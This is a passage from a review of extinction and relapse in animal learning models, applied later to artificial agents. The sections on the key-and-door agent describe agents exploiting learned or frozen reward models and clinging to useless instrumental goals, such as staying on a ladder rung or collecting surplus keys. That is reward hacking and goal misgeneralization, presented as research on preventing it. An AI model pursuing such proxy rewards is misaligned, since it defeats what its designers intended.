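P(cue→outcome) = P(cue←outcome) × P(outcome)/P(cue)

P(outcome) and P(cue) measure how often the outcome and the cue occur. Over a fixed set of trials, the formula gives the share of cues followed by the outcome, which is the same value a forward learner would get by counting. ANCCR's predictions differ from a forward learner's because its terms change at different times. The expected rate of rewards falls whenever rewards stop coming, but the animal can check what preceded a reward only when it gets one.

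Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones a day and sugar water follows 50 of them. The mouse then has a day of either standard or retrospective extinction. The table shows the results, assuming each reward moves the stored share a tenth of the way towards what just happened.

| | Stored share of rewards preceded by the tone | Rewards per tone | Expected chance of reward after the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
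| Standard extinction: 100 tones, no rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrospective extinction: 100 tones, 50 rewards at other times | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

The mouse stops licking in both cases. After standard extinction, the expected chance of reward returns to 0.5 as soon as the mouse notices that rewards are back, because the stored share never changed. After retrospective extinction, the mouse has to rebuild the stored share one reward at a time, as in the original learning. During retrospective extinction, the stored share declines by the same arithmetic as in temporal-difference unlearning, but it declines when a reward arrives rather than when one is missing.

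Retrospective extinction resembles the procedure for reinstatement, in which a few shocks without the tone bring fear back. The formula can accommodate both results. After standard extinction, a lone shock raises the expected rate of shocks, which revives the prediction, but it also lowers the stored share. A few lone shocks should therefore bring fear back, and many more should erase it. Suppose the expected rate starts at 0, and each shock moves it a tenth of the remaining way to one shock per tone and removes a tenth of the remaining stored share. The expected chance of a shock after the tone then rises to 0.09 after one lone shock and 0.25 after seven, but falls to 0.04 after thirty.

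### Five groups of mice

Jeong and colleagues trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time, and counted the licks between the tone and the reward. A precedes half of the rewards, so its stored share of rewards is 0.5. If only B then brings rewards, A's share should fall towards 0 and B's should rise towards 1.

After this training, the mice went through extinction of A, then extinction of both tones, and finally retraining under the original rule. The groups differed in how the researchers extinguished A.

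| Group | Extinction of A | Relearning of A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A without reward | Within a few trials, faster than first learning |
| Interleaved rewards | A without reward, mixed with B rewarded half the time | No faster than first learning |
| Interleaved rewards, dopamine suppressed | The same, with dopamine neurons silenced after each reward | Fast |
| Delayed rewards | A without reward for five days, then only B, rewarded half the time | No faster than first learning |
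| Delayed uncued rewards | A without reward, then rewards with no tone | Slow, and slow for B too |

In the interleaved group, 7 of the 19 mice never relearned to lick after tone A, while every mouse in the standard group did. The other 12 interleaved mice took about as long to relearn it as they had to learn it the first time, and their dopamine response to A also came back slowly. They relearned B quickly, however, so they were not simply worse at learning or less thirsty.

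Mice in the interleaved group had taken longer to stop licking after A, which might have affected their relearning. But within each group, the speed of extinction did not predict the speed of relearning, and the groups licked about equally little just before retraining. The interleaved group also showed less spontaneous recovery at the start of extinction sessions.

To test whether dopamine helps update the stored share, the researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed B. These mice relearned A quickly, as if those rewards had not weakened their memory of A. Control mice, which received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein, relearned slowly. The silenced mice drank the sugar water normally, so they had noticed it. But they licked less in anticipation after both tones, which ANCCR explains as a lower estimate of the reward's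 size.

Uncued rewards should lower the stored share of every cue that once preceded them, and the last group did relearn both tones slowly. An experiment with rats showed that the effect is specific to the reward. After the rats had learned one cue for sugar water and another for food pellets, free deliveries of one reward impaired recovery only for the cue that had predicted it.

### What latent-cause models can reproduce

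The 2007 model of Redish and colleagues reproduces the results of the standard and interleaved groups but not those of the group with suppressed dopamine. Rewards after B make the session look like training, so the agent stays in its training state and unlearns the value of A there. In simulations by Jeong and colleagues, neither the 2017 latent-cause model nor Cochran and Cisler's model reproduced the difference between the standard and interleaved groups.

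The 2007 model predicts that mice with suppressed dopamine will still relearn A slowly, but Jeong and colleagues accept that this wrong prediction may come from details of the implementation. A latent-cause learner could plausibly relearn quickly here, since the suppression pushed dopamine below its normal level. If the mice registered the rewards after B as disappointments, the whole session would have looked like extinction, giving them reason to infer a new cause.

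The group with delayed rewards is a stronger test because its first five days of extinction were the same as the standard group's. The rewards after B began more than two days after the mice had stopped licking to A, so the mice had already inferred whatever cause they used to explain the missing rewards. In the 2017 model from *The computational nature of memory modification*, rewards after B might well lead the animal to infer the training cause again, but the animal changes only the weights of cues that are present, and A never sounded in those sessions. A's weight should therefore have survived, and the mice should have relearned A quickly, but they did not.

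A latent-cause theorist could reply that the old value survived and the mice failed to retrieve it. The mice could have treated the later sessions as a third situation, in which B led to reward and A had no value. When rewards returned in retraining, they might have inferred this recent situation instead of the original one, and learned about A from scratch. None of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested works this way, so the reply would need a new model. Latent-cause researchers do not seem to have responded to the delayed-reward result so far.

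### Whether the memory is gone

Relearning can be slow even when the first memory survives, as Bouton found, and after occasional rewards during extinction, so slow relearning does not prove that the memory was erased.

The seven mice that never relearned A are also hard to explain by erasure. Erasure should return a mouse to its state before training, and all seven had learned A once, since the researchers excluded mice that did not. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a mouse that has unlearned an association may be more hesitant to act on it again. The mice might equally have learned that A brings no reward even when rewards are available, which would slow relearning without erasing anything. This explanation fits the interleaved group better than the delayed group, where A was absent from the rewarded sessions.

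Lindblom and Jenkins (1981) eliminated pigeons' responses to a cue by giving rewards independently of it, but the responses recovered once all rewards stopped. They should not have recovered if the free rewards had erased the association. Jeong and colleagues saw no recovery in rats when they followed retrospective extinction with standard extinction. It is unclear why the results differ.

The five groups of mice differed in what they received and when, but not in where they received it, so their results provide little evidence about renewal. A test in another place would help. ANCCR stores a separate association for each physical context, so retrospective extinction in one room should leave the association from another room intact. That would explain ABA renewal, but separate associations don't explain why fear learned in one room usually carries over to the next. Temporal-difference learning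 with separate states has the same problem.

### Alcohol, shocks and cocaine

Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison with alcohol, using one tone that was always followed by alcohol and another that never was. During extinction, some mice received no alcohol and others received it between tones. Mice that had received none quickly relearned the difference between the tones, but the others took much longer. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the alcohol with a foot shock and measured how long the mice stayed still during a 30-second tone. Mice that had received shocks between tones became selectively afraid of the tone paired with shock again only after extended training.

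Some preliminary evidence also comes from people. Recreational cocaine users who had taken the drug in a hospital research unit, away from the places where they normally used it, reported using less over the following year. These self-reports are weak evidence, because taking part in a drug study may change people's habits for other reasons. It is also unclear why taking cocaine in a hospital would change an association that ANCCR ties to another place.

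Such a treatment would raise an ethical problem because it requires exposing patients to the drug or the trauma again. It might also create new triggers, because if a patient repeatedly takes a drug in a clinic, the clinic's sights and routines could become cues for it. The researchers therefore suggest moving the association onto cues that the patient will rarely encounter.

They also tried to prevent relapse by interfering with the other part of the formula, the expected rate of rewards, instead of giving the outcome during extinction. After standard extinction, they silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, for five seconds after each reward in retraining. The mice relearned slowly for as long as the silencing continued. In other mice, some neurons in this region responded differently to rewards depending on whether they came every 15 or every 75 seconds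 on average, so the region carries information about the rate. But the silencing also slowed first learning, so it is hard to tell whether it blocked the rate estimate in particular or learning from rewards in general.

### When the extra rewards have their own cue

The strongest evidence against ANCCR comes from an experiment in which uncued rewards had a larger effect than cued ones. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice with an odour that was followed by water 75% of the time. They then added water to trials that had previously been blank, giving it without warning to one group and after a new odour to another. In both groups, the original odour was still followed by water 75% of the time.

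Half of all the water now came without the original odour first, so ANCCR predicts that the stored share of water preceded by that odour should have fallen from 1 to 0.5 in both groups. But only the mice that received water without warning licked less after the odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell more than the other group's. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of parameters, and none produced this pattern.

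Their own explanation uses temporal-difference learning. The prediction error at a cue is the rise in expected reward when the cue appears, so it depends on what the animal expected just before. Suppose waiting for the next trial is worth 0.1 and the odour raises the expectation to 0.7, giving an error of about 0.6. If water sometimes arrives during the wait, waiting might be worth 0.4, and the error at the odour falls to 0.3 although the odour's value has not changed. When the extra water has its own odour, it comes a few seconds after that odour. Discounting over this delay makes the wait less valuable than it is with unsignalled water, so the error falls less.

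For this to work, the model needs to represent the time between trials. Qian and colleagues assume two hidden states, one in which the next trial is some way off and another in which it is about to start. As time passes, the animal grows more confident that it is in the second state. The model combines temporal-difference learning with inference about hidden states, much like the hybrid models described earlier. The behaviour of the mice given unannounced water fits the model. They stopped licking for several seconds after an odour that never brought water, then gradually started again as the next trial approached.

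The experiment also shows that a response can fade while the cue's value stays the same. When the unannounced water stopped, the mice's licking after the odour immediately returned to its earlier level. ANCCR can explain this recovery too, because the odour had still been followed by water and would have kept half its stored share.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed these data and found that mice licked more on trials when the odour produced a larger burst of dopamine. The correlation averaged 0.33 on the last day of training, when the odour's value should have been stable. Licking also increased just after spontaneous bursts between trials, except in the group whose extra water had its own odour. They conclude that dopamine affects licking directly as well as through learning. This direct effect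 gives temporal-difference learning another way to explain changes in behaviour without changes in value, but it does not easily explain Jeong's results, because the standard and interleaved groups had similar reward rates during retraining.

### A network that learns its own states

The two hidden states in this model came from the researchers, who knew how the task worked. A value RNN instead has to discover useful states for itself. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, is a network whose activity depends on both its current input and its own previous activity, so it can keep track of past events. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes the value RNN with two equations:

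z(t) = f[z(t − 1), o(t)]

V(t) = w · z(t)

Here o(t) is what the animal observes at time t, z(t) is the activity of the network's units, and w is the set of weights that converts this activity into a value. The prediction error δ adjusts both w and the connections inside the network, which determine f, so the network learns what to remember while it learns to predict value.

Qian and colleagues trained networks of up to 50 units on the original odour task and then retrained them with the extra rewards. The networks reproduced the effects of both announced and unannounced water. Between trials, their activity settled into a steady pattern that corresponded to waiting for the next trial. Activity in larger networks matched the handmade hidden states more closely.

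A network like this could in principle preserve an old value by representing extinction with a different pattern of activity, without any rule for creating states. But in the simulations by Jeong and colleagues, the value RNN did not reproduce the difference in relearning between the standard and interleaved groups, or predict that the interleaved group would take longer to stop licking.

### Can generalisation between cues reconcile the results?

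Jeong and colleagues reply to Qian and colleagues that animals often treat cues as similar if they lead to the same reward. If the mice treated the two odours as similar, then even when the extra water had its own odour cue, every reward still followed one of these similar odours. The mice would therefore keep a shared association between the odours and reward, which would protect what they had learned about the original odour. Unannounced water would weaken both this shared association and the one specific to the original odour.

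Independent evidence supports this kind of generalisation. Qian's mice learned the new odour quickly, and the value RNN represented the two odours almost identically, which Qian and colleagues also took as a sign of generalisation. The same effect could explain why the interleaved group was slow to stop licking after A, since B was still followed by rewards.

However, the model that failed the 21,000 simulations did not include generalisation, and adding it makes ANCCR harder to test. Generalisation has to be strong enough to protect the odour through five sessions in Qian's experiment, but weak enough to let rewards after B erase the memory of tone A in Jeong's. Both could be true, because Qian's odour was still followed by water while Jeong's tone A was not. But the argument would be more convincing if researchers measured generalisation separately and used it to predict how much of the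 memory would survive.

### Faster extinction without the dopamine dip

Earlier evidence suggested that the dip in dopamine when a reward is missing drives extinction, since rats kept responding when researchers replaced the dip with a burst. Burwell, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Natural phasic inhibition of dopamine neurons signals cognitive rigidity*, found the opposite when they removed the dip without adding a burst. Working in mice, they attached a drug to dopamine neurons to block the inhibitory signals that cause natural pauses in firing. The drug did not noticeably change the neurons' steady firing or bursts.

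The mice had spent ten days learning that a tone was followed by sugar water. After receiving the drug, they heard that tone without the reward, mixed with a new tone that was followed by sugar water. They stopped licking after the old tone sooner than control mice did, and learned the new tone at the same speed. The drug mainly helped mice that learned the new tone quickly. Without the drug, such mice tended to keep licking after the old tone the longest.

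In plain temporal-difference learning, removing the negative error should slow extinction, because nothing would lower the tone's value. In the 2007 model of Redish and colleagues, removing the error should also remove the signal that prompts the agent to create a new state. Burwell and colleagues propose instead that natural pauses make an animal sceptical of evidence against what it has learned. They argue that the earlier experiments added artificial bursts, which may have rewarded the animals for responding and so made extinction look slower.

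Jeong and colleagues offer a related explanation based on ANCCR, in which a missing reward can itself become an event whose causes the animal learns, so the animal forms an association between the cue and frustration. Bursts of dopamine promote this learning and dips suppress it, so without the dip the new association forms faster and the animal stops responding sooner. In their data, mice with larger dips extinguished more slowly. That correlation fits the explanation, but it could also arise if mice with stronger expectations have larger dips and take longer to stop responding.

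Burwell's mice heard the old tone interspersed with rewarded trials of another tone, much like Jeong's interleaved group, so ANCCR predicts they would have relearned the old tone slowly with or without the drug. The experiment ended the day after the drug, before any relapse test, so it shows how dips affect the speed of extinction but not whether the memory survives.

### Another reading of gradual extinction and reminders

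Under ANCCR, unlike the latent-cause account, gradual extinction should leave the stored association intact, because the tone still precedes every shock even as shocks become rarer or weaker. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the animal learns to expect rare or mild shocks, and that this lower expectation reduces relapse.

This idea does not fully explain the experiments in the previous section. A lower expected strength cannot explain why an immediate drop to the weakest shock failed in the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, and a lower average rate cannot explain why the gradual and reverse schedules of 2013, which had equal numbers of shocks, had different effects. To explain these results, ANCCR would have to give more weight to recent shocks or to how the shocks were spaced.

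The model also needs some inference about situations to explain why a reminder before extinction can reduce relapse. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the pause after the reminder changes the usual spacing of the tones, so the animal infers that it is in a new context, where it has less access to the old memory. This is close to a latent-cause explanation, except that the animal infers the new context from the timing of the cues rather than from the missing outcome. Their explanation also implies that the memory survives, whereas the 2017 model attributes the benefit to unlearning.

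When the reminder is the outcome itself, ANCCR does predict some erasure. Jeong and colleagues cite experiments in which one shock or drug dose without a cue, followed by extinction, reduced relapse for all the cues linked to that outcome. A single outcome would have to change the stored association a great deal to have this effect, which may be possible if it comes after a long gap. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward or punishment is proportional to the time between them, so total learning over a fixed period does not depend on the number of pairings. A single shock after a day without any could therefore change the association far more than one of several shocks in the same session.

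## What each account predicts for an artificial agent whose payoff ends

The models described so far could also run an artificial agent, so they predict what it will do when something it learned to value stops being useful. Suppose an agent starts each episode beside a key. A locked door is around a corner, and if the agent brings the key, the door opens and the agent receives a reward of 1. After long training, the designers remove the door and wall up the opening. The key stays where it was, and the agent can't see from there that the door is gone. The agent can also ignore the key and do other work, which is worth 0.2.

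With a discount factor of 0.9, picking up the key is worth 0.9 at the end of training. Whether and how that value then changes depends on how the agent learns and whether it is still learning. The predictions for agents that store a single value, have fixed weights or have the key in their reward function follow from the update rule and published theorems. The predictions for agents that infer hidden situations or learn backwards from rewards are derived by analogy, because researchers built these models to explain animals.

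### The agent keeps learning and keeps fetching the key

On each wasted trip the agent carries the key around the corner, finds a wall and gets nothing. With a learning rate of α, the earlier formula for extinction puts the key's value after n trips at

V = 0.9(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, the value drops below 0.2 after 15 trips, and the other work becomes the better choice. With α = 0.01, this takes 150 trips. Once the value has reached its maximum, further training doesn't delay the drop.

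While the door is gone, the agent never stands at it with the key, so the value of that state stays at 1. Emptying the room behind the door would not preserve this value. If the designers put the door back, the key's value starts to rise on the first trip, before any reward has had time to affect it. Even from zero, it passes half its old level in 7 trips, whereas an untrained agent needs 17. A plain temporal-difference learner can therefore relearn faster than it first learned, without inferring hidden situations, because one state in the chain kept its value.

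This calculation assumes the agent stores a separate value for each state. In a neural network, similar inputs share weights, so the blank wall might at first get some of the door's value, and unlearning at the wall might lower the door's value too.

### The agent's weights are fixed

Developers often train a network and then use it with its weights fixed, which amounts to setting α to 0. The agent can make a thousand unrewarded trips without unlearning anything. Its behaviour can still change, but only because its input changes.

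If the agent could see the wall from the start, for example, and had met rooms without doors in training, it might leave the key alone at once. In the room described here it has to rely on memory, which the recurrent networks described earlier have. In one task in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, a reward followed an odour on 90% of trials, and the network's activity came to resemble a belief about whether a reward was on its way. A network trained on doors that sometimes disappeared might similarly lower its estimate of the key's value after a few failures, with no change to its weights.

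But if the designers clear the network's memory between episodes, the agent values the key at 0.9 again at the start of the next one. This relapse is complete, whereas in animals the extinguished response usually returns only in part.

A language model's prompt can serve as this memory. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model navigating a small grid picked up a key in 17% of runs even though there was no door to open. The experiment had never rewarded the model for fetching keys, so this was not a failure of extinction. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

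### The agent stops visiting the key

An agent that always takes the better option gives up the key after those 15 trips, and the key's value then stays at 0.19, as in the earlier example with the empty cupboard. If the designers had moved the agent to other work on the day they removed the door, then years later the key's value would still be 0.9.

Inferring latent causes doesn't necessarily help. The model in *The computational nature of memory modification* changes only the weights of cues that are present, so a key the agent never encounters keeps its value under every latent cause.

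Some animals do seem to correct a state's value without revisiting it. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a task in which each choice led to one of two states that could deliver a reward. A reward in one state reduced the dopamine response when the animal next reached the other, as if the animal had inferred that the other state was now less likely to be rewarded. By analogy, an agent that had learned that the door and the other work are never rewarded at the same time could lower the key's value without going back to the door.

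A learner that works backwards from rewards would also correct the key's value. If the agent's other work earns the same kind of reward, each reward arrives without the key and weakens the stored link between the key and the reward. This prediction is based on an analogy with the mice in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which were slow to relearn the link between a tone and reward after receiving rewards without the tone.

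### The agent infers hidden situations

Suppose the agent distinguishes an old situation, in which the key is worth 0.9, from a new one in which it is worth nothing. It values the key at the average over situations, weighted by how probable each one is given what it observes:

V(key) = Σₖ P(k | cues)Vₖ

After many wasted trips, it gives the old situation a probability of 0.02, so the key is worth only 0.018. The designers then hand the agent a single reward of the kind that used to lie behind the door. If such rewards came in 98% of episodes in the old situation and come in 0.5% in the new one, Bayes' rule gives

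P(old | reward) = (0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.8

| Moment | Probability of the old situation | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After the reward | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| After one more wasted trip | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The agent goes straight back to the key. An agent with a single stored value would not, even if the reward had come through the door, because one success with α = 0.1 would raise the key's value only from 0.02 to 0.11.

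The relapse is short because one unrewarded trip is strong evidence that the door is gone. But the agent assigns most of the negative prediction error to the new situation. If it updates each situation's value in proportion to that situation's probability, the old value falls by less than 1%. With the same probabilities each time, a hundred such relapses would leave the old value at about 0.43, still high enough for the next reward to send the agent back.

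The size of the jump depends on how often each situation produces a reward. If the old situation had produced one in half of all episodes and the new one does so in 5%, the same reward raises the probability from 0.02 to only 0.17, and the agent stays away. The calculation also assumes that each situation produces rewards whether or not the agent has the key. If the agent instead expects rewards in the old situation only when it brings the key, a free reward is no more likely there than in the new situation, and the agent's belief hardly changes.

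In Cochran and Cisler's model, a long delay would also raise the key's value to 0.45 without any reward, because the agent would again consider both situations equally likely.

The evidence that rewards work in this way comes from animals choosing between actions, which is closer to the key than a tone followed by a shock. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that models with Bayesian beliefs best explained both the choices and the dopamine release of mice when the better of two options switched without warning. In the two-step task, rewards affected the next choice, but switching dopamine neurons on or off at the moment of the outcome did not. This is hard to explain if each reward changes a stored value through dopamine, and easier to explain if the reward is evidence about a hidden state.

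To lower the old value itself, the designers would have to make the agent's negative prediction errors large enough to drive learning but small enough that it does not infer a new cause. *The computational nature of memory modification* predicts a "sweet spot" between the two. With the settings from the earlier gradual-extinction example, the first omission of a reward of 1 lowers the old value by 0.31α, because the learner mostly infers a new cause. Omitting a reward of 0.7 lowers it by 0.48α, and omitting one of 0.25 lowers it by 0.22α.

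### The reward function pays for the key

In all the cases so far, only the door paid. Suppose the reward function, the rule that decides how much reward the agent gets, also pays 0.3 each time the agent picks up the key. When the door goes, the key's value becomes

V = 0.3 + 0.9(1 − α)ⁿ

The part of the value that came from the door disappears as before, but the value levels off at 0.3. The agent then expects 0.3 for picking up the key and receives it on every visit, so the remaining value never starts to extinguish. Since 0.3 is more than the reward for the other work, the agent never stops fetching the key.

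*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) argues that reward functions easily come to include such rewards. In its example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes them has mistaken a means for an end.

To make this precise, they write r for the true reward of each state and V\* for its value, meaning how much extra reward an ideal agent would collect by starting there. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if

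c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point. β is the degree of conflation, and at β = 1 the proxy treats value entirely as if it were reward.

They then construct a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1. It can stay there, receiving −1 at every step, or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. In the example, the instrumental goal is holding the key and the terminal goal is opening the door.

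Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01, so a full cycle takes about 102 steps. The table compares the average reward per step under the true reward and under a proxy that matches it everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy gives 5.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving through all three states | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

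An agent trained on the proxy holds the key forever and never opens the door, because holding the key gives a reward of 5 at every step, while opening the door gives 100 only once in about 102 steps. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

With these numbers, β needs to be only slightly above 2% for this to happen. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. If the designers remove the door but keep the proxy, the threshold falls to about 1%, because holding the key now only has to beat the common state.

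Conflation can arise when designers reward progress by hand to speed up learning, or when a program learns the reward function from people's choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the program is designed on the assumption that the person prefers the clip with more reward. But people also consider where a clip leads. If two one-step clips start in the same state, the person's choice depends on the difference in value between the states they end in, and the program records that difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if unlimited comparisons of this kind link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

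Their example from a real program is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can return to the top of the ladder any number of times. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The experiment comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and is weaker evidence for conflation than it first appears. In most of their runs, a program judged the clips by the true game score, so the reward model could not have learned human foresight from those judgments. They point out that learned rewards could be imprecise over short intervals, and that agents could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. The reward model may have rewarded the top rung because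 reaching it came shortly before something that scored. The agent would behave the same way, but because of poor timing rather than a person's beliefs about what is useful.

Ibarz and colleagues also found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark the useless behaviour as bad, and the reward model changed. A value written into a reward function can therefore fade, but only if someone notices the behaviour and corrects it, because the agent's own prediction errors don't change the reward function.

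Another remedy is to reward progress and then take the reward back. Marklund and colleagues cite a method by Ng and colleagues (1999) that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to s′, where Φ is the designer's guess at how promising a state is. The agent gains reward when it picks up the key, loses reward when it puts the key down, and loses a little at each step while holding it. These amounts cancel over time, so the bonus can guide the agent to the door without making the key worth having once the door is gone.

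The theorems about getting stuck cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to fit their definition only loosely. They name two conditions that should make agents in other environments vulnerable to getting stuck: the agent can rarely return to high-reward states, and it can often return to valuable states that give little reward. Most keys meet the second condition, and removing the door is an extreme case of the first.

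### An old value or a goal in itself

An agent that keeps fetching a useless key may have an old value that it hasn't yet corrected, or it may be pursuing the key for its own sake. The two look the same on any single trip, but the prediction error is negative if the value is outdated and zero if the reward function rewards fetching the key. More visits with learning switched on should therefore end the first kind of behaviour but not the second.

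*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of why an agent acts that doesn't require looking inside it. An agent takes an action in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would be just as good if it also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if she were sure they would grow anyway. To test why an agent takes the key, the designers could leave the door open permanently. An agent that wanted the key only for the door would then leave the key behind.

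The test assumes that the agent adapts well to the change, but an agent that relies on stored values may not at first. It would keep fetching the key out of habit until it learned that walking straight through earns just as much reward, and if its weights were fixed, it might never learn this. The designers would have to let it relearn before drawing a conclusion.

The choice of environment also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent rewarded only for chests with one also rewarded for keys, in mazes where opening each chest takes a key. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two agents behave similarly because every key is useful. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the second agent makes long detours for keys it can't use. Agents also collected surplus keys in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). These results show that the behaviour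 continues when it is no longer useful, but not whether further learning would end it.

An agent can also store a value for a goal instead of an action. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes agents that choose their own goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 when reached. While such an agent's goal is "get the key", it behaves as if the key were an end in itself, but its choice of goal may still depend on a learned value that can fall. Gershman cites an experiment by Cushman and Morris in which people efficiently pursued goals that had been rewarded before, even when another plan would have brought more reward. Temporal-difference learning about goals could explain this.

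Gershman himself proposes that agents choose goals by expected surprise, measured as the true value of a goal minus the agent's estimate of it. Once the estimate is accurate, the difference is zero. Such an agent would stop pursuing the key even if the reward function rewarded every visit, so the prediction that extinction never starts applies only to agents that maximise reward.

### Five tests

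The relapse experiments on animals suggest five tests for the agent with the key. To test savings, the designers put the door back and compare how many trips this agent and an untrained one need before they fetch the key reliably. For context return, they train the agent in one building, remove the door in another, and return the agent to the first, still with no door. The single-reward test gives the agent one reward without the key. For gradual phase-out, the designers shrink the reward behind the door in steps before removing the door, and check whether the agent relapses less later. For uncued reward, they give many rewards without the key before putting the door back. If the agent's weights are fixed, the designers should clear its memory at the start of each test, because recent experience could hide what the weights still contain.

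An asterisk marks predictions derived by analogy from animal models.

| Test | Single stored value, still learning | Fixed weights | Infers hidden situations* | Learns backwards from rewards* | Reward function pays for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Some, if the door's own value survived | Nothing to relearn | Fast relearning | Fast relearning | Nothing to relearn |
| Context return | Only if each building has its own stored value | Fetches the key wherever the input resembles training | Fetching returns | Fetching returns if links are stored by place | Fetching never stopped |
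| Single reward | No change | No change unless memory or input registers it | Fetching can return at once | Slight rise in the key's value | No change |
| Gradual phase-out | No protection | No lasting effect | Less relapse if the steps are small enough | Link survives, but a lower expected reward may limit relapse | No effect on the payment for the key |
| Uncued reward | Key's value unchanged | No lasting effect | Old value survives, so relearning stays fast | Link weakens, so relearning is slow | No effect on the payment for the key |

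## What experiments on artificial agents show

Of the five tests proposed for the agent with the key, experimenters have come closest to running context return and savings. The most direct work on context return comes from researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, who build reinforcement learners to study extinction. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot learned with a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table of values. Its camera gave it a strip of 30 coloured pixels. The input did not label the context, but the maze was lit red during training and white during extinction.

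Reaching the end of either arm earned 1 point, and during training the left arm earned a 10-point bonus. After 300 trials, the researchers changed the light from red to white and removed the bonus. After another 300, they brought back the red light but not the bonus. The robot kept turning left for about 50 trials under the white light and then gradually stopped. When the red light returned, the robot chose the left arm 59% more often than at the end of extinction.

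This ABA renewal depended on the size of the robot's memory. Like many deep reinforcement learners, the robot used experience replay, storing its recent steps and training on random samples of them. The main version stored 5,000 steps. A version that stored only 150 learned the maze equally well and stopped turning left sooner, but it showed no renewal. Walther and colleagues compare this version to animals with a damaged hippocampus.

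### Why replay produces renewal

Nothing in training has taught the network to treat red and white light differently. Ignoring discounting and a small cost per step, it assigns the left arm a value of about 11 under either light. Without the old experiences, every unrewarded trial lowers this shared value towards 1, and the preference for the left arm disappears under both lights.

With replay, the network trains on red trials that earned 11 points and white trials that earned 1. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, the best single value is 6, which is wrong by 5 every time. The network can reduce this error only by making the value depend on the light. It ends up with a value near 11 under red light and near 1 under white.

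Measurements inside the network fit this explanation. After training, the network's higher layers responded similarly to the two lights. After extinction, their responses were clearly different, and the difference shrank again once the left arm also stopped giving rewards under red light. In the robot with the small memory, the responses stayed similar throughout.

The robot therefore shows renewal without calculating which situation it is in or using a rule to create new states. But the old value survives for a different reason than in latent-cause models, because the robot keeps retraining on the old rewards. Its memory discards the oldest steps first, so a long enough extinction should remove the last rewarded trials and weaken renewal. In a second maze, where the robot learned to avoid a shock zone, renewal grew steadily with memory size and was reliable only above about 4,000 steps.

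The robot also showed ABC renewal under mixtures of red and blue light. This renewal was weaker than ABA renewal, and weaker still when the mixture contained less red, as in Pearce's model of generalisation between similar patterns. Renewal required a lot of exploration. In the shock-zone maze, it was strongest when the robot acted at random on 25 to 35% of steps. With much less exploration, the robot followed its old path throughout extinction, so the response was never lost and could not be renewed.

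Walther and colleagues also ran Redish and colleagues' 2007 model in the T-maze, with simplified inputs. Some of its agents never stopped turning left, and the others changed their behaviour on the first unrewarded trial. The deep network's slow decline looks more like an animal's, although the 2007 model was designed for different tasks.

### Does the network's map explain the relapse?

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, looked more closely at what changes inside such a network. Their maze had 238 positions, with white light during training and blue light during extinction. Many units became active mainly at particular places, much like place cells in an animal's hippocampus. Changing the light changed this map. Of the units that responded to a particular place under at least one light, only about 6% did so under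 both. The earlier map and the old behaviour came back when the white light returned.

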